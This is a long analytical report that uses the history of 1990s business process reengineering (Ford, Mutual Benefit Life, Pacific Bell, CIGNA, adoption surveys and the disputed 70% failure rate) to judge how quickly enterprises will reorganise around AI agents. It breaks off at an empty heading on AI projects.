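# What the Reengineering Era Predicts About the Pace of Enterprise AI Adoption

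## What was reengineering, and why compare it with AI agents?

Business process reengineering, or simply reengineering, is the redesign of a company's work from scratch around information technology, aimed at large gains in cost, speed or quality. In the early 1990s, few ideas had more influence on American managers. The name came from Michael Hammer, a computer scientist who gave up a professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and became a consultant. According to *Revisiting Reengineering*, Art Kleiner's retrospective in strategy+business, Hammer coined it in 1987 while working with the Index Group, a small consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, co-founded by James Champy.

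Reengineering reached a wide audience through the Harvard Business Review, where Hammer (1990) published *Reengineering Work*. Hammer argued that American companies had spent heavily on computers and gained little because they used them to speed up existing procedures, which he called "paving the cow paths". Many of those procedures dated from the 1950s, and some had never been designed at all. In Hammer's example, a company sends its foreign accounts to the corner desk because twenty years ago Mary sat there and spoke French. Using a computer to send the accounts there faster would be little improvement.

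Hammer and Champy turned the argument into a best-selling book, *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), in which they also guessed how often such efforts failed. They defined reengineering as the "fundamental rethinking and radical redesign" of a firm's processes to achieve dramatic gains in cost, quality, service and speed. The word "processes" is central to this definition. Davenport and Short's *The New Industrial Engineering* (1990), a study of nineteen companies published the same summer as Hammer's article, defined a process as "a set of logically-related tasks performed to achieve a defined business outcome". A process has a customer, inside or outside the firm, and usually crosses departments. For example, the process of ordering supplies runs from the person who needs the goods, through the purchasing department, to the supplier and back.

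Companies mostly manage departments, which causes problems when work crosses them. At one manufacturer that Davenport and Short studied, nobody had ever measured the time between a customer's order and its delivery. Sales, credit checking and shipping each believed it had perfected its own part, but the whole process was slow and clumsy. Champy later summarized the book's message in *Expert Voice*, saying that firms should redesign work "in terms of processes rather than tasks or departments".

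### Ford's invoices

In the early 1980s Ford employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. Management expected tidier procedures and new computers to cut that number by about 20%. Then it learned that Mazda, a Japanese carmaker partly owned by Ford, did the job with five people. After allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford estimated that its accounts payable department was five times as big as it should be.

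Under the old procedure, the purchasing department sent accounts payable a copy of each order. When the goods arrived, the receiving dock sent a copy of its own record, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk matched 14 items of data across the three documents and, if they agreed, issued the payment. Accounts payable spent most of its time on the cases where they disagreed, when a clerk had to hold up the payment and find out why.

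Ford chose to remove the cause of the mismatches rather than buy software to help clerks investigate them faster. Under the new process, a buyer entered the order in a shared database and sent no copies to anyone. The clerk on the dock looked up each delivery at a terminal, accepted it if it matched an open order, and sent it back if no order existed. The computer compared the part number, unit of measure and supplier code, and prepared the cheque. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. At least one supplier, whose own accounting relied on invoices, kept printing them and threw them away.

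Headcount fell by 75% in the parts of Ford that adopted this process. Davenport and Short, and later Kleiner, left out this important limit when they told the story.

The gain came from a new rule that Ford would pay when it received the goods instead of when it received the invoice. Accounts payable could not have made that change alone, and Hammer reported that Ford found it futile to redesign only that department. Receiving clerks had to learn to use a computer and decide whether to accept a shipment. Buyers became responsible for the accuracy of what they entered, including the address for the cheque.

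### The life insurer

Mutual Benefit Life, the eighteenth-largest life insurer in the United States, did something similar with applications for policies. By Hammer's account an application went through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. The company could do it in 24 hours at the very best, but 5 to 25 days was typical, and the file spent most of that time travelling between desks. (Another insurer estimated that its staff worked on an application for 17 minutes out of the 22 days it spent in the system.)

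The president demanded a 60% improvement in productivity. His managers saw that shared databases could give one person all the information, and that an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a case, could help someone with limited experience make sound decisions. So the company abolished the old job descriptions and created the case manager, who handled an application from arrival to finished policy. Doctors and senior underwriters advised on hard cases but did not take them over. Turnaround fell to an average of two to five days, with a minimum of four hours. Case managers could process more than twice the previous volume of applications, and the company eliminated 100 field office positions. It also had to rewrite its pay scheme, which had no grade for someone with a lot of responsibility but no subordinates.

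Davenport and Short described the same redesign differently from Hammer. They counted 40 steps, more than 100 people and 12 functional areas. They reported a target of a 40% improvement, and the new process was still a small trial, whose managers were confident of reaching the target within a few months. The trial had also shown that some cases needed more than one person, including specialists such as lawyers or medical directors, and a pool of typists. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of application or different moments in the project. Either way, the size of the improvement is less certain than Hammer's figures suggest.

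In July 1991, a year after both articles, Mutual Benefit asked New Jersey's regulators to take control. It was the largest failure of an American life insurer up to that time. The company had put $5.1 billion, nearly 40% of its assets, into commercial mortgages and property, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mutual Benefit Insurance Fails After Run on Assets* (1991), and when the loans went bad, policyholders rushed to cash in about $1 billion of policies. The state moved the remaining policies to a successor company in 1994, and the original insurer ceased to exist in 2001, according to the New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance's *Inquiry to Mutual Benefit Life Insurance Company*. Because property lending caused the collapse, it doesn't show whether case managers worked, but it leaves one of Hammer's two model redesigns with a very short record.

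### Hammer's rules and a more cautious version

Hammer drew a set of principles from cases like these. The best known is to organise around outcomes instead of tasks, as the insurer did. Others are to capture information once, at its source, to let the people who need a result produce it themselves, and to let those who do the work make the decisions, with controls built into the process. Another principle concerned geographically dispersed operations, such as purchasing at Hewlett-Packard. The company had more than 50 manufacturing units, each with its own purchasing department, which provided good service but got poor discounts. It kept the local departments, gave them a shared database of suppliers, and added a small central unit to negotiate for all of them.

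Hammer's tone was as important as his principles. He wrote that reengineering could not proceed in "small and cautious steps", that it was "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result", and that only executives with vision, and perhaps a touch of fanaticism, would get it through.

Davenport and Short wanted much of the same with less drama. They set out five steps:

1. Decide what the business is trying to achieve and set ambitious targets.
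2. Choose a few critical processes to redesign.
3. Understand and measure those processes as they are.
4. Look for what information technology makes possible before settling on a design.
5. Build a prototype of the new process.

Davenport and Short differed from Hammer mainly in their last step. They advised firms to pilot a new process, perhaps alongside the old one, fix what went wrong, and only then phase it in. After that, they wanted firms to improve it continuously, following Toyota's model. They also warned that cost-cutting alone was a poor goal, and included the quality of working life among the aims of a redesign. When the British arm of Xerox reorganized around processes, its managing director kept a partly departmental structure, partly because he feared that an entirely new one would be too much change at once.

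### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with limited human direction. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, similarly describes agents as systems that sense their surroundings and act on them partly on their own, using tools when a goal requires it. It reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that divide up a larger job. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, includes only systems that can make substantial changes in the world through tools, which excludes chatbots that only converse.

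Suppose, for example, that a pump maker orders 200 rubber seals, and the supplier ships 180 but bills for 200.

Suppose the firm adds an agent to its existing process. The agent reads the emailed invoice, finds the order and the dock's record, detects that 20 seals are missing, and drafts a message to the supplier for a clerk to approve. A job that took the clerk half an hour now takes two minutes. Purchasing, the dock and accounts payable work as before, and the payment still waits for the supplier's answer.

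Now suppose the firm rebuilds the process around the agent. It tells its suppliers that it will pay for whatever arrives, without invoices. The agent monitors the stock of seals and orders more from approved suppliers, up to a spending limit. When 180 seals are counted at the dock, the firm automatically pays for 180. The agent asks the supplier whether the other 20 are coming and, if not, buys them elsewhere. One employee is responsible for the supply of seals from the first shortage to the final payment, and handles whatever the agent cannot settle. The billing dispute never arises because suppliers send no invoices. To make these changes, the firm has to renegotiate with its suppliers, decide how much money the agent may spend unsupervised, and reassign or lay off its payables clerks.

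A good deal of the rebuilt process is simply Ford's. The agent contributes the ordering and the chasing, which at Ford remained people's work.

The pump maker can more or less buy the added agent today. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes software that monitors a mailbox, extracts the details from each invoice, identifies the supplier and drafts an entry for a human supervisor to check. A further feature, which Microsoft scheduled for preview in January 2026, matches invoices against orders and receipts, as Ford's clerks did until Ford abolished the step. Such a product can still be reasonable, because a small business lacks the power Ford had to tell its suppliers to stop invoicing, and in many countries the tax authorities require an invoice anyway.

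The two versions of the pump maker show the difference between adoption and reorganisation, which talk of "AI uptake" can obscure. Adoption means that a firm or its staff use a technology, whether or not the work around it has changed. Reorganisation means that the firm has changed its processes, jobs and lines of authority to build work around the technology. The pump maker adopts AI when it uses the invoice-reading agent, but it reorganises only when the dock's count triggers payment.

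### The same advice again

Firms now hear Hammer's argument almost word for word. Guidance on agents from the consultancy Deloitte quotes Brent Collins, an Intel executive: "Don't simply pave the cow path." McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* calls for companies to reimagine their workflows "from the ground up", with agents at the core. DeMent (2026), in *AI productivity starts with redesigning the work*, uses the example of order-to-cash, the process that runs from a customer's order to the collection of payment. He writes that sales, supply chain and finance can each meet their targets while the customer suffers delays and errors, because companies organise around expertise rather than outcomes. Davenport and Short's manufacturer had the same complaint in 1990.

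Consultants sell redesign, as Hammer did, so their agreement is weak evidence that it works. But others share their view. The research paper *From Augmentation to Reconstruction (2026)* says AI can usefully assist people within existing workflows in the short term, but predicts that the greatest disruption will come from redesigned tasks, tools and environments. Davenport, now a professor at Babson College, has returned to the subject in *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI*. He writes of "AI-driven reengineering" and expects the largest benefits in broad processes such as order management and procure-to-pay, which is the process Ford rebuilt.

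The advice is the same, but there is a serious argument that the outcome will be different this time. In *Design Processes to Evolve with Emerging Technology*, Accenture executives Sharma, Guan and Wilson (2026) describe the old re-engineering projects as painful and episodic because coordinating people and information cost so much. They argue that agents can take over that coordination, and that a firm can test a new process in a digital twin, a working computer model of its operations, before changing the operations themselves. Redesign would then become cheap and continuous. If they are right, a forecast based on the 1990s will underestimate the pace of adoption.

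Davenport's article supports the opposite view. He argues that putting a new process into practice is harder than designing it, because it takes new systems, skills and behaviour, and getting people to work in new ways is never easy. Simulating a process does not persuade a purchasing manager to give up authority. Agents could also slow reorganisation down, because a firm has less reason to replace an old system if an agent can use it as it stands. Microsoft's invoice agent moves through the accounting software's pages and enters data as an employee would, with almost no setup, whereas Ford's new process required a new database and new duties on the dock.

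In the 1990s companies could buy computers, read advice on reengineering and study examples of it. This report examines how quickly they then rebuilt their work, which of them succeeded, and how much of the delay came from obstacles that an AI agent can remove.

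## How fast did reengineering spread, and how long did one project take?

By 1994, four years after Hammer's article, most large American companies told pollsters they were reengineering. Redesigning one process and putting it to use across a company commonly took two to three years, so many of these companies cannot have finished their first project. The surveys of those years therefore mostly measure how widely the idea had spread.

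### Who said yes

In 1994, CSC Index, formerly Champy's Index Group, reported that 69% of US companies had some reengineering initiative in place (Balachandran, *Business Process Reengineering*, 1999). That figure applies to the companies surveyed rather than to all American businesses. American Banker's *Bigger is better in reengineering, study finds* describes a CSC Index study, apparently the same one, of 600 companies in North America and Europe, including 47 North American banks. CSC Index also sold reengineering services, so it stood to benefit from a high figure.

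A telephone survey from July 1994 has a clearer sample. Pitney Bowes Management Services, which sold outsourced office services, paid for it. The research firm Kane, Parsons & Associates interviewed whoever made the decisions about reengineering at 100 companies on Fortune's list of the 500 largest publicly held American industrial companies. According to PM Network's *Reengineering increases productivity and empowers employees* (1995), 83% had introduced reengineering initiatives. The margin of error is about seven points either way.

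Among companies with more than 10,000 employees, 91% had reengineered something, compared with 71% of the smaller companies. The smaller companies were still among the largest industrial companies in the country, so the survey doesn't show what a firm with 200 employees was doing. Of the 17 companies that had not reengineered, most said management saw no need.

Among the same managers, 70% of those whose companies had reengineered reported higher employee productivity, and 60% believed that employees felt empowered. But 68% also reported harm to the workforce. Most of these said that employees had become more afraid of losing their jobs (75%) or felt overburdened by new responsibilities (55%), and 69% said that employees saw reengineering as an excuse for downsizing. Asked for the biggest single challenge, 38% named getting employees to change, the most common answer. Managers in charge of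 a project are poorly placed to know how staff feel about it and have reason to describe it favorably, so their reports of harm are easier to believe than their reports of empowerment.

Two other estimates are lower. In 1996 the pollsters Louis Harris & Associates found that 60% of the companies they surveyed had undertaken a formal reengineering project in the past two years, mainly to cut costs, as Balachandran also reports. This doesn't necessarily mean that interest had fallen since 1994, because the question counted only formal projects from the past two years. In 2002 the Cutter Consortium, a consulting firm, reported that only 49% of the companies it surveyed had active redesign projects in the mid-1990s, according to Bucken (2002), in *Process Management Cutter survey*. Estimates for roughly the same years range from about half of companies to more than four fifths.

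### What a yes meant

Much of that spread comes from loose use of the word "reengineering". For its report *Reengineering* (1995), the market research firm INPUT interviewed managers at 18 European companies and public bodies between late 1994 and mid-1995. Only one of the 18 accepted Hammer and Champy's definition as practical for their own organisation, and several saw no real possibility of applying the idea. INPUT also interviewed 18 consultancies and technology firms. About half accepted the definition in name only, a quarter used the word for rethinking corporate strategy, and another quarter used it for ordinary process improvement. INPUT concluded that people had come to use the label for almost any attempt to improve a business.

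Eighteen European organisations are a small sample, but the American evidence is similar. In the Pitney Bowes survey, the most common initiatives were simplifying processes (87%), putting steps in a logical order and place (83%), combining several jobs into one (80%) and outsourcing ancillary work (77%). Mutual Benefit Life combined jobs when it created case managers, but a company that had shortened a few forms and outsourced its photocopying could also truthfully have said it was reengineering. Banks used the term just as loosely. American Banker's *Deep cuts in name of reengineering can do more harm than good* describes projects ranging from companywide redesign to modest attempts to improve the workflow in one line of business.

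A stricter test was available. Stoddard, Jarvenpaa and Littlejohn (1996), in *The Reality of Business Reengineering*, drew one up after studying 35 companies that claimed to have reengineering projects. To qualify, a project had to:

- involve more than two functional areas of the company
- focus on a business process, rather than on a technology or a department
- change organisation, culture and information technology at the same time
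- aim for an improvement of more than 50% in cost, quality, speed, customer satisfaction or market share

Even this test covers only what a company set out to do, so a project could pass it and achieve little. None of the surveys applied a similar test. Their figures are best read as an upper limit on reorganisation, and the true share was probably much lower.

### The peak and the fall

Bain & Company's figures are the best guide to the trend because the consultancy asked executives the same kind of question year after year. Respondents marked which of 25 management tools their companies used. Bain's *What's today's special at the consultants' cafe* reports that 67% marked reengineering in 1993, 71% in 1994 and a peak of 78% in 1995, then 64% by 1997. *Management Tools 2001*, also from Bain, reports that the share was down to 38% by 2000.

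Satisfaction with reengineering fell before its use did. Early users rated it highly, but in 1995 they began to complain of poor morale, lost trust and weaker teamwork, and ratings plummeted the same year use peaked. Bain & Company's *Management Tools & Trends 2011* (2011) cites reengineering as a warning against adopting a tool because competitors use it or the business press is full of it. Reengineering's satisfaction ranking dropped from fifth in 1993 to 21st in the late 1990s. Part of the fall in use may be harmless, since a company that has rebuilt its order process doesn't need to rebuild it the next year. But in 2000, 17% of the companies that had used reengineering in the previous five years had given it up, compared with 11% for the average tool.

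These numbers are rough. Rigby, who ran the survey, mailed more than 10,000 questionnaires a year and got very few back. In North America in 1999, 214 of 11,824 executives replied, or 1.8%. *Management Tools and Techniques* (Rigby, 2001) puts reengineering's use that year at 44.9% in one chart and 53% in another. The 1993 figure is for North America, while the 2000 figure is worldwide. These problems are too small to explain a drop from 78% to 38%, but a change of five points from one year to the next means little.

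Bain also asked executives which tools they expected to use the following year. For 2001, 48% expected to use reengineering, ten points more than were using it in 2000. Bain advised caution because companies had used fewer tools than they forecast in nearly every year of the survey. Forecasts based on executives' stated plans, whether for reengineering or AI agents, are likely to be too high as well.

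### One project from start to finish

Pacific Bell, the California telephone company, began reengineering in late 1990. Its first project concerned Centrex, a service that gave business customers call forwarding, conference calling and similar features from the company's exchange. Centrex was losing ground to equipment that customers could now buy and run on their own premises. An order typically took 5 to 15 days to fill and often involved 11 computer systems and 8 to 10 people in several departments, who passed paper to one another.

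Stoddard and colleagues interviewed more than 25 people at the company and reconstructed the project month by month. The project, which used consultants from CSC Index, aimed to cut internal costs by 75 to 80%, eliminate errors, satisfy every customer, and provide service whenever the customer wanted it, including on the same day.

A team of 13, several of whom knew nothing about filling Centrex orders, designed the new process in 60 days. The design was close to Mutual Benefit's. A single case manager would handle 80% of orders from start to finish, using an inventory of ready-made feature packages. For the other 20%, specialists in different places would work on the order at the same time through shared software.

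| Date | Months since the design team began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | 0 | Design team starts work |
| June 1991 | 2 | Team completes the design |
| August 1991 | 4 | Four smaller teams start planning a trial |
| October 1991 | 6 | Work begins on software for the trial |
| November 1991 | 7 | Company picks four high performers from a pool of volunteers |
| January 1992 | 9 | Trial starts in Region A |
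| May 1992 | 13 | Trial ends; analysis and presentations to the regions follow over the summer |
| July 1992 | 15 | Region D starts a pilot |
| November 1992 | 19 | Region E starts a pilot |
| Early 1993 | 21 to 23 | Regions C and G start pilots |
| Spring 1993 | 24 to 26 | Region F starts a pilot |
| 1994 | 33 or more | Regions A and B plan to start pilots |

The project's executive sponsor had expected the redesign and pilots in all seven regions to take six to nine months. The company planned 18 months for the rollout, which would have ended in October 1992 if counted from the start of the design team. At that point, one region had a pilot. Stoddard and colleagues concluded that 30 to 36 months was more realistic. That estimate was still partly a forecast, because at the end of 1993, after 32 months, two regions had not begun, including Region A, which had held the trial.

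The trial had gone well. Orders took an average of 2.3 days instead of the usual five, and the team could provide same-day service when necessary. But it handled only simple orders, and its four members were keen and unusually able. The regions then had to get similar results from ordinary staff under everyday conditions.

The pilot regions got about half of what the design had promised, and all of them missed the 1991 targets. In the four regions with comparable figures, the cost of an order fell by 36 to 50%. Errors fell by 20% in one region and 50% in another; the other three had no earlier error rates. At least 99% of customers got service when they wanted it. Managers considered the results a radical improvement, and in 1993 the company launched a programme of 80 further changes covering all its main processes.

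### Where the time went

Design took two of the 32 months. Most of the other 30 went to four things that the team had not planned for at the start.

The first was agreement with the unions, which represented about 70% of Pacific Bell's employees. Managers and local union leaders had to understand and accept the new jobs before anyone could fill them permanently. In some regions the two sides got on well enough to try out the new roles before renegotiating the contract. In two others, managers expected long negotiations and left the jobs as they were. They instead moved everyone who worked on Centrex orders into the same room, which also made orders faster and more accurate but added office space costs. Those regions planned to adopt the new roles once the national union and head office had settled pay and responsibilities.

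Each region also repeated part of the design work. Before its pilot, it spent two to four months studying how it currently filled orders, then chose the parts of the central design that suited it. Two regions aimed to cut costs by half and another by 40%, while one manager said some would have been happy with 10%. Head office never ordered anyone to adopt the new process, which frustrated some. "Management and labor should mandate this process," one regional manager complained.

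Stoddard and colleagues argue that Pacific Bell's senior management could not have imposed the design, though they acknowledge that reengineering zealots would say an order would have been quicker. They point out that the company's culture encouraged regional managers to act as entrepreneurs, and that redesigning the process gave the regions a sense of ownership. They also found that the region that achieved the most had the most visibly involved general manager. However, some of the delay came from Pacific Bell's recent decision to split itself into seven regional businesses, and a more centralised company might have saved several months.

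The third cause was that the company had to select and train employees for a job in which one person did what 8 to 10 had done before. The idea of a team working on the same order at the same time from different buildings was especially hard to explain, and the company dropped it for the trial and put the team in one room.

Finally, the design depended on software that would draw on 10 to 12 old systems and present them as one. Pacific Bell formed a group to build it in 1992, and at the end of 1993 the group was still working on the programs for order inquiries, inventory and scheduling. Some regions wrote their own in the meantime. Banks had the same trouble, and in the CSC Index survey they named getting information systems in place as the main obstacle to their goals.

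An AI agent that operates old systems through their screens, as Microsoft's invoice agent does, might have considerably shortened the wait for software, but it is less clear that the gains would have come sooner. One regional manager estimated that 80% of the productivity improvement in his region came from putting people together in teams, and the rest from new technology. The pilots cut costs by a third to a half without most of the planned software. Stoddard and colleagues had seen other companies use missing software as an excuse for not introducing a new process they had already shown to work.

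### Was twelve months ever realistic?

Hammer and Champy advised that twelve months should be enough to get from making the case for change to the "first field release" of a new process. Pacific Bell came close to that, with four people filling real orders nine months after the design team began and a first regional pilot after 15. But the twelve months excludes the slower work that follows the first release. A manager who took it as the time needed to change a whole company would have underestimated by a factor of two and a half to three.

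Stoddard and colleagues followed 12 projects at eight organisations, including Pacific Bell's, and write that the other 11 were bearing out what they found there. INPUT's *BPR Triggers Outsourcing Demand* (1994) points to a similar conclusion, putting the typical project at two to three years, in phases of three to six months. In spring 1994, INPUT telephoned 56 large American companies and government bodies that had each carried out at least one reengineering study. Companies used short phases to get dramatic results early, and often paid for later phases with the savings from earlier ones. INPUT also noted that reengineering had existed as a separate consulting practice for less than three years. Few of those projects can have finished, so the estimate must rest partly on plans, and Pacific Bell's plan underestimated the length of its project by a year or more.

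A company could count as a user of reengineering in these surveys long before its project was finished. Pacific Bell could have reported using it from late 1990, about 20 months before any of its regions had a pilot. By the end of 1993, more than two thirds of companies in Bain's survey were using reengineering, but Pacific Bell's project, an acknowledged success, had still not reached two of its seven regions.

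### Redesign comes back inside the software

Companies took up reengineering again after 2000. The share of Bain's respondents who used it rose from 38% in 2000 to 61% in 2004, according to Bain & Company's *Management tools* (2005), which covers 960 executives. *Management Tools and Trends 2007* (Rigby and Bilodeau, 2007) reports 69% for 2006.

Some of that rise came from respondents marking more tools in general, an average of 10.4 in 2000, 13 in 2004 and 15 in 2006. The 2006 survey also included 348 executives from China, where the use of management tools had doubled in two years. Reengineering's rank among the tools is more reliable evidence. Food Logistics' *IT broadly seen as competitive differentiator in new executive survey from Bain* reports that it rose from 19th to 10th between 2002 and 2004, when companies were using fewer tools overall.

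New technology had much to do with the revival. Paul Harmon, the consultant who presented Cutter's findings, told Bucken that most managers had reacted to the failures of the 1990s by scaling their projects down, well below what the books recommended. The internet and email then made it easier to connect employees, suppliers and customers. By 2002, 83% of the companies that Cutter surveyed had redesign projects under way.

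Champy and Weger (2005), in *Reengineering*, describe another way companies returned to reengineering. Many of the large projects of the time involved an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which is packaged software that runs a company's standard processes, such as finance and purchasing, on one shared database. In the early 1980s Ford had to work out for itself how to match orders with deliveries in one database, but twenty years later a company could buy software with that process built in.

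The practice recovered better than the name. Alter (2006), in *October 2006 Business Process Improvement Survey*, called reengineering "out of favor" and noted that a used copy of Hammer and Champy's book sold for a penny. Yet 66% of the IT executives in his survey said business process improvement, a related but milder approach, was their department's top priority. In Bain's surveys, use of reengineering was down to 50% for 2008, and in 2010 it was not among the ten most-used tools (Bain & Company, *Die Top 10 der Managementinstrumente über die Zeit*).

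Packaged software could spare companies much of the design work and some of the programming, but at Pacific Bell the design had taken only 60 days. Companies still had to do the slower work of agreeing on new jobs, training people and persuading each region, and Champy and Weger focused their advice there. They passed on the recommendations of a chief executive whose ERP project had met its goals: assign the best people to it full-time, make everyone accountable for results, and resist customising the software. Other executives, they wrote, were privately hoping that the second round would not drain their companies' resources endlessly.

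## Did most reengineering projects fail?

Most reengineering projects probably delivered less than their sponsors had promised, as Pacific Bell's did. The commonly cited 70% rate of outright failure is much less reliable because it began as a guess. Similar figures now circulate about AI projects, and some have a similar history.

### How a guess became a statistic

The guess comes from Hammer and Champy's 1993 book. After several chapters of success stories, they conceded that, by their "unscientific estimate", "as many as 50 percent to 70 percent" of the organisations that tried reengineering "do not achieve the dramatic results they intended" (quoted in Cook 2020, *Debunked*).

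Hammer and Champy set a demanding standard. By their definition, Pacific Bell's project failed, even though its pilots cut the cost of an order by more than a third.

CSC Index, Champy's firm, reported in 1993 that about a quarter of 300 North American projects were not meeting their goals, then speculated that the share might be closer to 70%. Only the first figure was a count, though it may well have been too low, since many of those projects can't have been finished.

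Hammer soon regretted the number. In *The Reengineering Revolution* (1995), written with Steven Stanton, he complained that people had distorted a simple description into a rule, and wrote that "There is no inherent success or failure rate for reengineering." Hammer made his living from reengineering, so he had a motive to say this, but he also had a point. Even an accurate count of failures up to 1993 would only have reflected how those companies approached reengineering, and a company that took a different approach could expect different odds.

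By then other people were using the number without its qualifications. Bain & Company opened an article by stating that 70% of all reengineering efforts fail, "according to the concept's own inventor". It replaced the range with a single figure and left out both the word "unscientific" and the point that the estimate was about companies missing dramatic results. Bain then offered its own approach, which it said could "turn a 70% risk of failure into a near-guaranteed success". A journal article, *Business Process Re‐engineering*, stated as an established fact that over 50% of projects failed.

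Kleiner went further in his retrospective for strategy+business. He wrote that a series of studies in the early 1990s had "established" that 70% or more of reengineering initiatives made things worse, through confusion, delays and resentment, but he named none of the studies. Hammer and Champy made a different claim. They would count a company that wanted to cut costs by 60% but cut them by 30% as a failure, even though it ended up better off.

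By 2000 the figure had spread from reengineering to every kind of organisational change. Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School called it a "brutal fact" that about 70% of all change initiatives fail, but gave no source. In 2008 their colleague John Kotter estimated that more than 70% of needed change falls short, counting changes that were never launched. Later citations mostly lead back to these two sources. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, written by a former consultant, Bain consultants repeated the figure in 2008, relying on a 2002 article that had taken it from Beer and Nohria. In 2021 McKinsey cited Kotter.

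*Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (Hughes, 2011) examined five of the best-known published sources for the 70% failure rate, including Hammer and Champy's book, and found no valid and reliable evidence behind any of them. Earlier that year, in the same journal, *Success and failure in organizational change* (Burnes and Jackson, 2011) had reported "substantial evidence" for the figure. Hughes's article had little effect. A decade later, in *Reflections*, Hughes (2022) described how the editors of a special issue of another journal, Human Relations, had cited it in support of the statement that large-scale changes tend to fail. He asked for a correction, and the journal refused on the ground that readers can legitimately interpret a paper in different ways.

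Hughes showed that nobody had measured the failure rate of organisational change, of which reengineering is only one kind. He did not show that most change succeeds. Hammer and Champy had seen many projects, and their guess about missed targets may have been roughly right. But a forecast can't rely on that guess, especially not on later versions of it.

### One set of projects, three failure rates

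The question is hard to answer partly because "failure" can mean several things. Suppose ten companies each try to halve the cost of a process, and each needs a cut of at least 15% to recover what it spent on the redesign. The invented results after two years are as follows.

| Project | Change in cost of the process | Reached the 50% target? | Got its money back? | Better than before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
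| 1 | −58% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −52% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | −50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | −42% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | −36% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | −30% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | −22% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | −6% | No | No | Yes |
| 9 | −3% | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | +8% | No | No | No |
| **Failure rate** | | **70%** | **30%** | **10%** |

The failure rate depends on the definition of failure. It is 70% by Hammer and Champy's definition, 30% if failure means not recovering the money spent, and 10% if it means making things worse, as Kleiner put it. All three figures could be accurate, but a reader who heard only "70% failed" would probably imagine that seven in ten companies ended up worse off.

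Bain's article describes a real case of this kind. A drug company designed a new European headquarters that would have needed half as many people in several departments. The chief executive and his team could not bring themselves to cut that many, so they cut staff by 25% and carried out the other recommendations. Decisions became faster, and Bain counted the project as successful though not radical. It would probably be a failure under the definition in the article's opening sentence, or at least under Hammer's.

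This still happens with newer surveys. In Lean Blog's *Do 90% of Lean Transformations Really Fail?*, the consultant Mark Graban criticized a 2020 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) headline that 70% of digital transformations fall short of their objectives. BCG's 70% combines 44% that created some value but missed their targets with 26% that created little value and no lasting change. The scores came mainly from 825 senior executives rating their own companies' efforts.

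StrategyU collected surveys of large corporate change efforts that reported success rates from 12% to 88%. The 12% figure is from Bain, which counted a company as successful only if it had fully achieved its original ambition. The 88% figure is from Prosci, a firm that sells training in change management, and covers only projects with excellent change management.

Whether a project looks like a failure also depends on when it is assessed and who is asked. Pacific Bell's rollout had barely started on its planned completion date. StrategyU quotes a 2003 study of restructuring at 11 American hospitals, which found that staff could believe cost and quality had got worse when both had improved.

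Cândido and Santos, whose work Graban describes, tried to make published failure estimates comparable for total quality management, a gentler improvement method of the same era. They counted a programme as a failure if a company planned it but never carried it out, or carried it out with poor results. The average failure rate was 37.7%. When they looked at estimates for business strategies in general, they found the evidence behind most of them "outdated, fragmentary, fragile or just absent". The 37.7% is therefore an average of other people's estimates, many of them weak, and it concerns a different method from reengineering. Still, it shows how far a failure rate can fall when researchers apply a single definition of failure.

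### Better evidence from the 1990s

Three studies from the period are more informative than the 70%, mainly because they looked at actual projects.

Hall, Rosenthal and Wade (1993), three McKinsey consultants, examined reengineering projects at more than 100 companies and analysed 20 of them in detail for *How to Make Reengineering Really Work*. They found that a process could improve dramatically while the business as a whole did not. One company cut the cost of its finance function by 34%, but its operating income stalled. An insurer cut its claims processing time by 44%, but its profits fell.

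Their explanation was that many projects were too narrow or too shallow. A narrow project redesigns an activity that accounts for a small part of a business unit's costs, so even a large saving barely changes the total. A shallow project changes the sequence of work but not the things that keep the old way in place, such as roles, incentives, skills and the organisation chart. Ford's accounts payable project was narrow in this sense, because it involved a few hundred clerks in a company with hundreds of thousands of employees. Twenty projects are too few to yield a failure rate, and McKinsey's consultants had an interest in recommending broader and deeper redesign. Still, their distinction adds a definition of failure that the table above leaves out, in which a project meets its own target but makes no visible difference to the company.

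Grover, Jeong, Kettinger and colleagues (1995), in *The Implementation of Business Process Reengineering*, surveyed 105 organisations with reengineering experience about the problems they had met and how well their projects had gone. Problems with managing change were the most closely tied to poor results. Technical competence mattered too, but was not enough by itself. The same people rated the problems and the outcome, so a manager whose project had gone badly may have remembered more resistance than there was. Still, the finding agrees with what happened at Pacific Bell.

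The best account of repeated reengineering projects at one company is *Business Reengineering at CIGNA Corporation* (Caron, Jarvenpaa and Stoddard, 1994), which follows the large American insurer from 1989. By 1993 CIGNA had completed more than 20 projects and saved more than $100 million. Each dollar it spent on them eventually returned two to three dollars.

Only about half of CIGNA's reengineering efforts produced the kind of benefit the company had expected at the start. This is the closest figure we have from the era to a first-attempt success rate, the share of redesign projects that deliver the expected benefit without a restart. CIGNA often tried again, and one function needed three attempts before its new process worked.

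CIGNA had started with a pilot in a unit of about 150 people. The pilot took 18 months, six more than Hammer and Champy advised for a first release, though it covered the whole unit. The company then applied what it learned to larger and more complicated parts of the business, and its managers accepted that some attempts would fail.

CIGNA's reengineering programme returned far more than it cost, even though half its projects disappointed at first. A high failure rate, even an accurate one, therefore doesn't show whether reengineering was worth doing. It is a useful guide to how quickly companies can change, because second and third attempts take time.

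Other companies probably did worse than CIGNA. Caron was a CIGNA executive, and companies whose projects went badly seldom help write articles about them. The most striking results that Caron and colleagues reported, such as a 42% cut in operating expenses and a 50% rise in customer satisfaction, come from projects with major payoffs rather than from a typical one. Some results are also hard to interpret. Caron and colleagues wrote that cycle times "improved by 100%", which presumably means that the work went twice as fast, since it can't have taken no time at all. For a large company with no special talent for redesign, half is probably a generous estimate of first-attempt success rather than an average.

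### The same questions about AI projects

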